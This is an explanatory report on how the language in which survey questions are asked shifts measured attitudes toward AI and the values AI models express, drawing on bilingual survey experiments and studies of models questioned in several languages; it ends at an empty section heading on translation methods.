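# How the Language of a Question Changes Measured Preferences About AI Across Cultures

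## The data, and where language enters it

Pollsters, AI companies and academic researchers compare what people in different countries think about artificial intelligence (AI), which answers from AI systems they prefer, and which values the systems themselves express. In these comparisons, a Brazilian answers in Portuguese and a Japanese respondent in Japanese, and a researcher can ask one chatbot the same question in both languages. The elicitation language is the language in which a person or model is asked a question and answers it. When Brazilians and Japanese give different answers, the difference may partly reflect what they think of AI and partly come from the language, the translation, or the kind of people the questionnaire reached. Anyone who uses such figures to write regulation, or to train a model for users in many countries, needs to know roughly how large each part is.

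### Three kinds of data

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running survey of values in many countries that researchers often use as the human baseline for models, asked people whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed the provisional answers of 40,960 people in 24 country samples: 19,389 were favourable, 14,414 were unfavourable, 4,730 had not heard of AI, and most of the rest did not know. Flanders and Nungsari point out that although all the answers are in one file under one codebook, this cannot establish that the national translations are equivalent. In Morocco and Singapore, nobody is recorded as not having heard of AI, which could be explained by differences in the questionnaire or its translation as well as by universal familiarity.

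Preference data are human judgements of which of several AI responses is better, and developers use them to train or rank models. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements from 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. One prompt was "Help me talk to my mom," and respondents picked one of four replies. The traditional reply urged obedience and gratitude towards a parent, the balanced one recommended both honesty and respect, and the "secular-rational" one treated the conversation as a problem to solve by analysis. The fourth was the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers scored the first three replies 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively and averaged each person's scores over the prompts, leaving out the default replies in the main analysis. Professional translators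 translated nearly all the prompts and replies into the local languages, so an Italian who passes over the traditional reply may dislike its advice, or may only dislike the translator's word for "obedience".

Researchers also give questionnaires to the models themselves. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models in English, Spanish and French on the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. The models received each statement separately, with no record of earlier answers, and had to return a single digit from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models in seven languages and compared the answers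 with those of people interviewed for the WVS in the same language.

### Why a table of countries hides the language

Most published comparisons are between countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Readers who compare two countries in this way are usually also comparing answers given in different languages, without noticing.

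*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) lists exactly one survey language for each of its 13 countries, such as Portuguese in Brazil, Korean in South Korea and Arabic in the United Arab Emirates. Each national average is therefore the sum of a country effect and a language effect. If the language effect were five points higher and the country effect five points lower, every figure in the table would stay the same. Statistical adjustment does not help, because the country already determines the language.

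In a YouGov poll of nine Western countries in August 2025, only 25–28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, against 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. The results divide the English-speaking countries from the rest, but they do not establish that the language of the question caused the gap. The English question may sound harsher, English-language news about AI may be gloomier, or people in these four countries may have more to fear from AI. Canada has millions of French speakers, so splitting its results by interview language would be more informative than the national figure.

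Some designs partly separate language from country. Van Liemt and colleagues used English in India, Nigeria and the United States, so a gap between Nigerians and Americans in their data cannot come from translation. The use of English could still contribute to the gap, because no Nigerian in the survey answered in Hausa or Yoruba, and nobody knows how they would have answered in those languages. In Zhang and colleagues' Indian sample, half the respondents read Hindi and half read English, but they chose which. This makes the two groups harder to compare. As Peytcheva (2020) explains in *The effect of language of survey administration on the response formation process*, people who choose their mother tongue may differ from those who choose the mainstream language in education, in how much they have adapted to the surrounding culture, and in how readily they say "don't know". Peytcheva also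 thinks it is premature to attribute every difference between language versions to self-selection.

### What an observed difference contains

Suppose interviewers in two countries read out the statement "AI will do more good than harm" and count how many people agree. The gap between the two percentages is a sum:

observed difference = true difference + translation effect + language effect + response style + sample composition + random error

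Each term stands for the gap between the countries that arises from that source, and each can be positive or negative.

The true difference is the gap in the attitude itself. People in one country may expect better medical care from AI while people in the other expect layoffs, and their answers would still differ under any fair wording of the statement.

A translation effect is a change in answers caused by a difference in meaning or strength between translated wordings. In a natural German version of the statement, AI will *mehr nützen als schaden*. *Nützen* means to be of use, which is a weaker claim than doing good, so a German who finds AI useful but slightly sinister could agree with the German sentence and reject the English one.

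The language effect is the change that remains when the translations are equivalent, because the language evokes different norms, memories or (in a model) training data. Someone who reads technology news in English and talks to her parents in Turkish may think of chip makers when interviewed in English and of her father's job when interviewed in Turkish. One special case is what psychologists call the foreign-language effect, in which people sometimes judge differently in a language they learned later than in their native one. To tell a language effect from a translation effect, researchers can commission a second, independent translation. The shift should remain in the new version if it comes from the language, but change if it comes from one poorly chosen word.

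It is debatable whether a language effect counts as error. A Turk who lives her whole life in Turkish has no purer opinion underneath the one she gives in Turkish. If a government wants to know how its citizens will receive a policy announced in Turkish, the Turkish answer is the right one. The effect becomes a problem when someone compares that answer with a Briton's and attributes the whole difference to what the two publics believe about AI.

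Response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on content, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing the ends of a scale. Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in humans. Researchers can detect it by asking the same people about opposite statements. If 60% of a sample agree that AI will do more good than harm, and 55% agree that it will do more harm than good, then at least 15% have agreed with both. A translation problem in a single word or a favorable view of AI would be less likely to produce this overlap.

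The format of a question determines how much a habit of saying yes can affect the answers. While preparing AI questions for more than 140 countries, the polling company Gallup tested a question asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that interviewees resisted the choice, and one said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup now asks a separate yes/no question about each feeling. This suits mixed feelings better, but it also lets people who are inclined to say yes do so every time.

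Sample composition means who answers in each language, and these groups can differ in age, education, migration history or enthusiasm for AI. An English questionnaire in India reaches only Indians who read English comfortably, and they may well be the ones who already use chatbots at work. Van Liemt and colleagues list no Nigerian respondent over 34, while about one in ten of their German respondents is 65 or older. They weighted the answers to match each population, but weighting only changes how much each respondent counts, so it can't make up for age groups with no respondents. A composition effect is different from a real difference between populations. Nigeria is a younger country than Germany, and if young people like AI more, the part of the gap between the two national averages that comes from this age difference is real.

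Random error is what chance contributes. Another thousand respondents, drawn the same way on the same day, would give a slightly different percentage.

The middle terms vanish when people with the same underlying attitude give the same expected answers whatever their group or language. Psychometricians, who study how tests and questionnaires measure people, call this condition measurement invariance. It has three levels, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance also requires that each question reflect the attitude equally strongly in every group (equal "loadings"). Scalar invariance also requires that people at the same level of the attitude have the same expected answer to each question, whatever their group (equal "intercepts"). Comparing averages across groups requires scalar invariance.

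The sum is a simplification. It needs further terms when surveys differ in date or method, such as telephone versus web. It also doesn't separate out cases where identical words refer to different things. In Gallup's 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called any AI tool "ChatGPT". If people elsewhere think of factory robots, they are judging a different technology, and that discrepancy is counted as part of the "true" difference unless interviewers probe for it.

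### A 12-point gap, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. In Country A, 62% of 1,000 respondents agree that AI will do more good than harm, compared with 50% of 1,000 in Country B, a gap of 12 points. Interviewers used language *a* in Country A and language *b* in Country B.

Researchers then find 2,000 people in Country B who speak both languages, and toss a coin for each to decide the language of the interview. Of those interviewed in language *a*, 57% agree, compared with 52% of those interviewed in language *b*. Because the assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance in age, schooling or fondness for gadgets. The researchers therefore attribute the 5-point difference to language. This difference combines the translation effect, the language effect proper, and any part of response style that people change along with the language.

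The remaining 7 points still include any response style that people keep in both languages, any difference in who answered the two national surveys, and chance, so they can't be reported as how much more optimistic people in Country A really are. With simple random samples of these sizes, chance alone gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way on both the 12 and the 5. Subtracting one uncertain number from another adds to the uncertainty, so the margin on the 7 is about 6 points, and the remainder could lie anywhere from 1 to 13.

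The true difference could also be larger than 7 points. If Country A's sample contained too many people who distrust AI, and this lowered its figure by 4 points, the true difference would be 11. Similarly, two countries with identical percentages may disagree a good deal if a translation effect cancels out the difference.

There is a further complication in the subtraction itself. Write M(A, *a*) for the share of people in Country A who agree in language *a*, and likewise for the other combinations. The experiment splits the gap by inserting what people in Country B would say in the other country's language:

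M(A, *a*) − M(B, *b*) = [M(A, *a*) − M(B, *a*)] + [M(B, *a*) − M(B, *b*)]

12 = 7 + 5

Researchers could also run the experiment in Country A and insert M(A, *b*). If bilinguals there shift by only 2 points between the languages, the same gap splits into 2 points for language and 10 for everything else. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they agree only if changing the language shifts both populations by the same amount, so a careful study would report both figures.

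M(B, *a*) is also an odd quantity, because most people in Country B may not speak language *a*, and no interview can reveal what they would say in it. The experiment measured the shift among bilinguals, so applying the 5 points to the whole country assumes that monolinguals would shift by the same amount, which may not be true. Bilinguals often have more schooling or a migrant background. They may use one language at work and the other at home, so that changing the language changes what comes to mind, whereas monolinguals use the same language for everything. If their second language is weak, the shift may also include a foreign-language effect that a native speaker in Country A would never show. These are reasons to think the 5 points too high for monolinguals. The figure could also be too low, because a bilingual who knows how the original reads may understand what a clumsy translation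 was meant to say, while everyone else would be misled.

### The same sum for a language model

Much of this difficulty disappears with a model. A researcher can put the statement to the same unchanged model in both languages and observe both answers. Languages don't have to be assigned at random, and no respondent chooses one, so there is no sample whose makeup could differ between languages, as there is in a survey. Answers can still be missing, though. When the language of the prompt was the only cue, Wedgwood and colleagues obtained usable answers to 99.7% of the questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but only 85.1% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hedged or refused on the others.

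Translation can change a model's answers just as it can a person's, since both read the translated words. Levy Yeyati and colleagues state that their main comparison, which uses the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, cannot separate the effect of language from that of the questionnaire version. They therefore ran further versions of the questionnaire.

Training can also make a model's answers depend on the language of the question. A model learns from far more text in some languages than in others, the texts discuss politics and technology in different terms, and developers may correct its behaviour more thoroughly in English than in other languages. Outsiders seldom see the training data, so they can measure the shift in answers but not trace it to a cause.

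In a model's answers, random error comes from the way the model picks its words, which is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Levy Yeyati and colleagues set it to 0.5 and ran the whole questionnaire four times per model and language, so they could compare the shift between languages with the variation between runs. At a temperature of zero, the four runs would have given nearly the same answers, making the results look misleadingly precise.

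It is doubtful that human response styles carry over to language models. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, some with two named options ("valid" or "void") and some in yes/no form. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, would have produced extra agreement in the yes/no form. In English the models leaned towards "no" instead, and all but one did so even when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" amounts to agreeing. GPT-4o picked the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when the options had names, and said "no" 2,145 times when the same choice came as a yes/no question. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. These models are now old and legal texts are a narrow test, but the result is enough to show that researchers can't simply apply the correction used for human respondents. Models have response biases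 that depend on the form of a question, and researchers have to measure them separately in each language.

When one model answers in two languages, there is only one respondent, so nothing corresponds to the true difference between two countries. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore treat a shift between Spanish and English as a property of the measurement rather than a change of political belief. Two models questioned in the same language can still differ.

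Comparing a model's answers with people's brings back the factors that shape human answers. In the data of Wedgwood and colleagues, the French speakers are Canadians, and the English speakers come from Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. A model that answers in English "like English speakers" is matching a group whose make-up depends on where interviewers happened to use English. Wedgwood and colleagues also ask whether a model's answers should change with the language at all, since it is unclear that merely speaking a language implies anything about a user's values.

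## Experiments that assign people an interview language

In 1989 and 1990, interviewers for the Latino National Political Survey questioned Latinos in the United States, some in Spanish and some in English. Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, found that answers differed between the two languages, sometimes markedly. Lee tested whether differences between the two samples, measurement error or social desirability (the wish to give an answer the interviewer will approve of) explained the gap, and none of them fully did. Lee and another political scientist, Efrén Pérez, later found that the pattern was not confined to issues that concern Latinos, such as immigration, according to Pacific Standard's *Where Do Latinos Stand on Major Political Issues?*

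These respondents chose their own language, however, so the self-selection that Peytcheva describes could still affect the results. Analysts can't adjust for traits the questionnaire didn't record, such as how closely an immigrant follows politics in their country of origin. A gap that remains after adjustment may therefore be due to language or to an unmeasured difference between respondents.

When researchers assign the interview language at random, people's own preference for a language can't explain differences in their answers. Jones and co-authors did this with 775 bilinguals in a study of Latinos' fear of deportation. Those who got the Spanish questionnaire reported more anxiety than comparable people who got the English one. As in the invented example of Country B, this difference still combines the effects of translation, language and response style. To separate them, researchers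 need to add something to the design, such as a set of questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the language.

### Estonian and Russian

Estonia suits such experiments because many people there are fluent in both Estonian, the language of the country's politics, and Russian, the first language of a minority. In *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions*, Pérez and Tavits (2018) ran two experiments there, with 262 and 1,200 bilingual adults. They expected that interviewing people in a minority language would bring ethnic divisions to mind. Compared with people who got the Estonian questionnaire, those who got the Russian one ranked ethnic relations as a more important political issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly.

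Pérez and Tavits (2019) also tested the effects of grammatical gender, in *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*. Russian nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, while Estonian has no grammatical gender. They predicted that bilinguals would express more liberal views on gender in Estonian, and an experiment with 1,200 of them supported the prediction. A second experiment gave the same result and found no shift in attitudes not obviously connected with gender. If Russian had simply made people readier to agree with whatever they read, their answers on these other topics should have shifted too.

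Pérez and Tavits later gathered this work in a book, *Voicing Politics* (2022). Gross (2023), in a favourable review also titled *Voicing Politics*, describes the gender differences as small but distinguishable from chance. For example, people who answered in Russian were slightly more likely to agree that women are more emotional and men more rational. The second experiment had only 262 respondents. The book also compares 170,000 survey respondents in 90 countries and finds differences in the same direction, but countries with genderless languages differ from the others in many ways besides grammar.

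The pair's third line of work is about time. Estonian speakers can talk about tomorrow in the present tense, while Russian requires a future form. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, Pérez and Tavits reasoned that the future would seem closer in Estonian, so people would be more willing to pay now for later benefits. *Voicing Politics* reports two experiments that support this. *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* reports a test in which bilinguals in 12 language pairs made a series of economic decisions. They tended to value future events less when the researchers addressed them in a language that separates present and future more sharply.

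The tense may not be responsible. *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting in English* compares English with Dutch and attributes the effect to words that express low certainty, such as "may" and "might". If this is right, speakers of some languages value future events less because the events sound doubtful, not because they sound distant. Many poll questions about AI concern the coming years, so a translator's choice between "will" and "may" could affect answers more than the grammar of the language does.

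In a critique also titled *Voicing Politics*, Anderson (2025) accepts that switching the language of a questionnaire can change the answers but rejects the explanation from grammar. Both Estonian and Russian can express the future through aspect, the verb forms that present an action as complete or ongoing, so the contrast between a language with a future and one without does not hold. Anderson also objects that the ethnic experiments asked which party was the "most nationalist", when every available Russian word for "nationalist" signals "anti-Russian". Russian speakers would be alert to that whether or not their language had minority status.

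In this report's terms, Anderson reclassifies a language effect as a translation effect. The argument is persuasive for the question about the party, where the Russian wording may have nearly given away the answer. It explains less well why people who answered in Russian also ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue. Researchers can also study vocabulary on its own by staying within one language. *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality* (Tavits and Pérez, 2019) reports three large experiments of this kind in Sweden, where a new gender-neutral pronoun exists alongside the words for "he" and "she".

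### English and Swahili

The fullest set of effect sizes comes from Kenya. For *How Language Shapes Public Opinion*, Rhee and Yang surveyed 1,549 people online between December 2021 and January 2022, randomly assigning them to an English or a Swahili questionnaire. Both are official languages taught in Kenyan schools, and neither belongs to a particular ethnic group or religion, so the choice of language did not suggest that the survey favored one group. But the languages differ in standing, with English used in laws, courts and most newspapers, and Swahili in markets and trade unions. Rhee and Yang therefore expected English to bring formal politics to mind. They took their questions word for word from the Afrobarometer, a regular survey of African countries.

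| Outcome | English minus Swahili, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Political knowledge | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
| Says they voted in the last election | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Says they took part in demonstrations | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |
| National versus ethnic identity | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Political influence of own ethnic group | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.10 |

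A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations means a typical person in the English group outscores about 62% of the Swahili group on questions such as the name of the interior minister or the length of a presidential term. On a yes/no question that divides people evenly, 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points and 0.51 is about 25. Effects of this size could easily matter in an international ranking.

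The interview language had almost no effect on answers to the two ethnic questions in the table, as one would expect if neither language belongs to an ethnic group. On some related questions, though, people who answered in English were less likely to think that a politician's main duty is to help his or her home community, and less likely to say their own ethnic group was treated unfairly.

The sample contained too many men, young people and residents of Nairobi and the Central region, who are easier to reach online. Rhee and Yang also dropped anyone who did not finish the survey or who failed a simple knowledge check. If weak readers of English quit the English version more often than weak readers of Swahili quit the Swahili version, the remaining English group would be better educated, which would bring back some of the difference between the groups that random assignment had removed. The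 gap in political interest, half a standard deviation, is probably too large to be explained entirely by this dropout.

### The same people in two languages

All these experiments compare one group's average answer with another's. If Swahili raised half the respondents' answers and lowered the other half's by the same amount, the averages would match and the experiments would miss the effect. Zavala-Rojas (2018), in *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research*, looked for changes in individuals' answers by asking the same people the same questions in two languages.

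The 255 respondents belonged to a panel of immigrants in the Netherlands, and all spoke Dutch as well as English (104 people), Turkish (55), German (35), Papiamento (31) or Arabic (30). In 2013 they answered questions in Dutch about their trust in parliament, the political parties and the police, their satisfaction with the economy, the government and Dutch democracy, and how much each of these needed to change. They then completed an unrelated questionnaire on subjects such as ideal body types and the succession of King Willem-Alexander, before answering the political questions again in their other language. Two translators worked independently on the Turkish, German, Papiamento and Arabic versions, and an adjudicator settled the differences between them.

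Zavala-Rojas first checked whether the questions worked in the same way in both languages, and found configural, metric and scalar invariance. Zavala-Rojas then estimated the latent correlation between each attitude in Dutch and the same attitude in the other language. A latent correlation is between the attitudes behind the answers, after a statistical model has removed the random error in individual questions. It should be 1 if language made no difference and nobody changed their mind during the interview. It was 0.78 for trust, 0.79 for satisfaction, 0.64 for the need for change in institutions, and 0.71 for the need for change in politics and the economy.

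The averages were similar in the two languages. On 11-point scales, mean satisfaction was 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language, and the mean for the need for change in politics and the economy was 6.98 in Dutch and 6.81 in the other. Zavala-Rojas had decided to disregard differences below 0.55, and both were smaller than that. A pollster could have used either language to estimate these immigrants' average satisfaction, but the choice might have changed a researcher's conclusions about which of them were dissatisfied and whether dissatisfaction went with unemployment.

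It is hard to say how much of the correlation's shortfall from 1 is due to language. Everyone answered in Dutch first, and no comparison group answered in Dutch both times to show how much answers change within one interview regardless of language. Respondents may also have remembered and repeated their first answers, which would raise the correlation. Pooling the five languages makes the result harder still to interpret. If the Turkish version raised everyone's answers by a point and the German version lowered them by a point, the overall average would barely change but the pooled correlation would fall, even though the rank order within each language group stayed the same. Zavala-Rojas could not analyse the groups separately because there were only 30 to 104 people per language.

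### Memory, norms, approval and comprehension

Theories of why the language matters fall roughly into four kinds. The one with the firmest evidence is that people recall something more easily in the language in which they learned it. Zavala-Rojas cites experiments in which Russian–English bilinguals remembered more from the part of their lives in which they had spoken the interview language. The Kenyan knowledge scores fit this well. Respondents who don't know who the interior minister is can't give the right answer just because they want to impress the researcher, although in an online survey they can look it up, which may be easier in English.

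A related theory, cultural frame switching, holds that using a language brings to mind the norms of the people who speak it. *Foreign cultural norms are better accepted in the second language* (Hu, Casaponsa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring the N400, a brain response that grows when a word fits badly with what came before. Chinese–English bilinguals read sentences that were acceptable in one culture but not the other, along with sentences that were true or false regardless of culture. They accepted statements that fit British culture more readily in English than in Chinese, while general-knowledge sentences produced similar responses in both languages. Poor comprehension of English would have affected both kinds of sentence, so this result favours norms over comprehension as the explanation. However, brain responses to sentences may not correspond to the opinions people give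 in surveys.

The theory did badly when researchers used it to predict opinions. In *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, Pérez, Lee and colleagues predicted that interviewing people in Spanish would increase support for public health measures against COVID-19, because Spanish is associated with pro-social norms. They preregistered the prediction and tested it on 1,645 bilingual Latino adults, but those interviewed in Spanish reported weaker support. The result was the same whichever cultural norms the researchers had primed, or brought to respondents' minds, beforehand. Even the researchers who had studied the effect of language longest got its direction wrong. An analyst who wants to correct a survey for this effect therefore has to measure it on the question at hand, because theory does not yet predict even whether it will raise or lower support.

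Social desirability is harder to rule out. In Kenya a questionnaire in English may look as if it comes from the government, and a cautious person might then claim to have voted and keep quiet about a demonstration. The answers fit this pattern, but they also fit priming, in which English makes formal politics easier to think about. Rhee and Yang tried to separate the two explanations by looking at fluency. People interviewed in English showed more political knowledge, interest and participation only if they spoke it well. Rhee and Yang count this as evidence for priming, presumably because even someone with poor English can recognise an official-looking form.

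That comparison is not randomized, because the experiment randomly assigned the language of the questionnaire but not how well people spoke English. As Rhee and Yang describe it, they compared fluent English speakers in the English group with people in the Swahili group sorted by their command of Swahili. Kenyans with excellent English have probably had more schooling, and may know more about politics whichever language they are interviewed in. A fairer test would compare fluent English speakers in both groups. The Estonian experiments offer a little more evidence against social desirability as an explanation. Pérez and Tavits found some evidence that the effect on gender attitudes weakened when they reminded people of social norms about acceptable behaviour, which suggests that the effect is strongest when people are not watching what they say.

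Respondents may also understand a question less well in one language than in another, and they rarely say so. *The Essential Role of Language in Survey Research* (Sha and Gabel, 2020) describes a study in which interviewers asked deliberately problematic questions in English, Spanish and Korean. People interviewed in Korean or Spanish were more likely to ask for clarification, but few did so in any language. Comprehension could account for part of the knowledge gap in Kenya. Kenyan politicians giving a speech in Swahili switch to English when they discuss title deeds and land, because Swahili has no familiar word for the issue. A Kenyan who converses easily in Swahili may therefore still struggle with a formal questionnaire in it, and a measure of conversational fluency would not reveal this.

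Feelings seem to play little part in these political surveys. Rhee and Yang estimated that anxiety and similar emotions accounted for 0.003 of the total 0.311 standard deviation effect of language on political knowledge. The deportation study, by contrast, measured a feeling as its outcome. Several explanations fit its result equally well. Spanish may remind respondents of relatives without papers, suggest that the listener is sympathetic, or carry more emotion for people who grew up with it.

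### Judging in a foreign language

Emotion is central to research on the foreign-language effect. Experiments typically take people who know a language well but learned it in a classroom, and randomly assign them to make a decision in that language or in their native one. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, traces much of the field to three studies of the framing effect that the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2012. People tend to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when a doctor describes a treatment by the 70% who survive, but more of them choose the gamble when the doctor describes the same treatment by the 30% who die. In Keysar's studies, this shift disappeared or shrank substantially when people read the problem in a foreign language. Later researchers repeated the finding with other languages.

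The usual explanation is that words have less emotional force in a language learned late. "Death" and "cancer" produce a weaker skin response in a language that someone began to study formally after the age of seven. If the thought of people dying drives the preference for gambling, that preference should be weaker when the words have less emotional force.

Moral dilemmas gave a similar result. People are more likely to accept killing one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. One research team found this effect both in native Spanish speakers tested in English and in native English speakers tested in Spanish, so it came from the language being foreign, not from English itself. Researchers first thought that a foreign language makes people reason more about consequences. Follow-up studies measured concern for the outcome and concern for the rule against killing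 separately, and found that a foreign language weakened both, but the rule more, so people who approve of the killing in a foreign language may also care less about saving the five.

According to the review, the effect tends to be absent when a problem is emotionally neutral or mostly numerical, for instance when participants see only a sum of money and a pie chart of the odds. Results on cheating are mixed. In one set of experiments, people who privately rolled a die for money lied less about the result in a foreign language, but another team found no consistent difference among Chinese and German speakers.

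Psychologists also disagree about whether using a foreign language makes people think more or less carefully. Reading in a foreign language is slower, which might encourage reflection, but it is also tiring. Hu, Suitner and Navarrete (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, tested both hypotheses on a familiar survey problem, the habit of saying yes. They randomly assigned native Italian speakers to read 100 personality traits in either Italian or English. The traits formed 50 opposing pairs, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", and participants answered "It's me" or "It's not me" to each trait. Someone who accepts one trait in each pair and rejects its opposite will say "It's me" half the time, so any excess indicates acquiescence.

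The first experiment, online with 193 people, found no significant difference. However, a programming error had lost the record of which English words participants knew, so the researchers couldn't leave out unknown words, and people may reject a trait because they don't recognise the word. The researchers did leave out unknown words in the second experiment (105 students) and the third (115 students, with the analysis registered in advance). In both, participants chose "It's me" more often in English, with odds about 16% higher in one and 18% higher in the other. Someone who says yes to half the traits in Italian would say yes to roughly 54% in English.

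Dropping unknown words only from the English version could have produced some of this. Unknown words are mostly rare, and participants chose "It's me" less often for rare words in both languages. Hu and colleagues adjusted for word frequency, which should remove most of the problem. The reaction times also support the mental overload explanation. Participants took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the difference was larger in English. On this account, people provisionally accept a statement in order to understand it, and rejecting it takes a second step that they skip more often when reading is hard. In the third experiment, participants who did worse on an English test said yes more often.

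### Surveys in English of people with another mother tongue

Many people answer surveys in a language that is not their first. Rhee and Yang note that the World Bank's surveys of Kenya, and even the Kenyan census, are often only in English. Sha and Gabel point out that interviewers and respondents in African surveys may have to use a language that is native to neither. Some researchers who study AI also question people in India and Nigeria only in English.

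Using a foreign language could affect answers to a questionnaire about AI in several ways. The Italian experiments suggest that it would raise agreement with a statement by a few points, whether the statement praises AI or condemns it. A survey made up mainly of favourable statements would then show more enthusiasm among people who read it in a second language.

Language can also change answers by changing how much fear a topic arouses. The 2026 review describes research by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, who asked Italians about hazards such as nuclear power and nanotechnology in either Italian or English. In English, the hazards aroused less negative feeling, and people judged their benefits higher and their risks lower. This is the closest parallel to AI in the literature described here. None of the experiments in this section asked about AI or algorithms, so applying their results to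 attitudes to AI is inference by analogy. The analogy with nanotechnology is good for people who know AI mainly from alarming headlines, but weaker for those who use a chatbot every day and judge it by whether it helps with tasks such as filling in a tax form.

Trust can shift answers in the same direction. Around the time COVID-19 vaccines reached Hong Kong, native Chinese speakers who read about them in English were more willing to get vaccinated than those who read the information in Chinese. The researchers attributed this to greater trust in the English text, which has little to do with emotional distance. English may have sounded more scientific or authoritative, and the same impression could make answers to a survey about AI more favorable. However, other experiments found that using a foreign language reduces optimism bias, the tendency to overrate the chances of good events and underrate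 those of bad ones. Answering in English might therefore make someone less afraid of AI but also less hopeful about what it will do for her.

It is also uncertain how many people in such surveys resemble the participants in these experiments. The typical participant learned English at school and uses another language in daily life. A lawyer in Lagos who has used English in her personal life since childhood may feel no emotional distance from it. The Kenyan experiment is a better guide for people like her than the Italian ones, because it compares two languages that are both part of ordinary life but have different roles. The foreign-language effect should be strongest among people who learned English late and rarely use it, and an English-only survey often misses those people.

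In most international polls, hardly anyone answers in a foreign language. Danes answer in Danish and Americans in English, so the effect of using a foreign language can't explain why YouGov found Danes more optimistic about AI than Americans, though memories, norms and wording still could. The gap was at least 14 points. The smaller effects found in Kenya would account for about half of it and the largest for all of it, but applying them to Denmark would be a guess, because they come from political questions in a country where the two languages have unusually distinct roles.

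### Bias, or two sincere answers

Suppose a bilingual woman reports more trust in the police when interviewed in Turkish than in Dutch. Researchers disagree about whether one of her answers is wrong. Rhee and Yang treat the effect of language as a distortion of public opinion that can mislead policymakers and especially hurt linguistic minorities. Lee thought that correcting for the effect would throw away information. In his view, interviews in Spanish and English evoke different experiences of being Latino in the United States, and comparing the answers is a way to study those experiences. Zavala-Rojas suggests that on some topics bilinguals can express two opinions, each prompted by the associations of the language they are using.

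The theory behind *Voicing Politics* supports this second view. As Gross explains, Pérez and Tavits draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people with little political information don't have finished opinions to report to an interviewer. They answer from whatever considerations are foremost in their minds at the time. Speaking Dutch may remind the woman of an officer who stopped her brother, while speaking Turkish may remind her of a police force she was glad to leave behind. She knows and cares about both. If Zaller is right, her attitude consists of all such considerations, and each interview samples from them.

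Anderson goes further and concludes that surveys do not identify beliefs or attitudes at all, whether in one language or two. Anderson argues that every question leaves part of its meaning to a context that respondents must fill in, and that no practicable questionnaire can control what they choose. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch results. If respondents filled in the context with no constraint, their answers in the two languages should have been only weakly related. Instead, the latent correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79 and the averages nearly matched, so something stable carried over from one language to the other.

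The dispute is easier to settle for factual questions. Because the Kenyan respondents were randomly assigned an interview language, about the same share of each group should have voted, but more of those interviewed in English said they had. People in at least one group were therefore misreporting, and two sincere opinions can't explain the difference. Similarly, the Swahili questionnaire appears to have underestimated what people knew. Surveys about AI also include factual questions, such as whether someone has used a chatbot in the past month. On these questions, a difference between randomly assigned languages is error, and usage records could in principle show which language gives more accurate answers.

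No such record shows whether AI will do more good than harm, so when each language brings different considerations to mind, there is no reason to call either answer distorted. But the view that both answers are sincere doesn't apply to someone who agrees because disagreeing takes more effort in English, or who misreads a word. Before claiming that a population holds two opinions about AI, a researcher would have to rule out these explanations, at least by including statements worded in the opposite direction and testing a second translation.

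Zavala-Rojas discusses three options for surveying bilingual people whose answers may differ by language. The first is to ask people at the start which languages they use and how well, then choose the interview language from their replies, which requires extra training for interviewers. The second is to interview everyone in both languages and average the answers. This doubles the work, and it makes sense only if the two answers are imperfect measurements of one opinion. If the respondent holds a different opinion in each language, the average may match neither. The third is to assign the language at random, so that differences cancel out across the sample. The survey organisation would need to know in advance who is bilingual, which it usually doesn't, and even people who use both languages daily may not feel comfortable discussing every topic in both.

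## Translating questions about AI

The bilinguals in these experiments answered translated questionnaires, so the translation may have caused part of the difference between their answers in the two languages. Translators of a survey about AI must translate the answer options as well as the questions, using technical vocabulary that is still new in many languages. Researchers mostly check the translation with one of two procedures.

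### Back-translation and team translation

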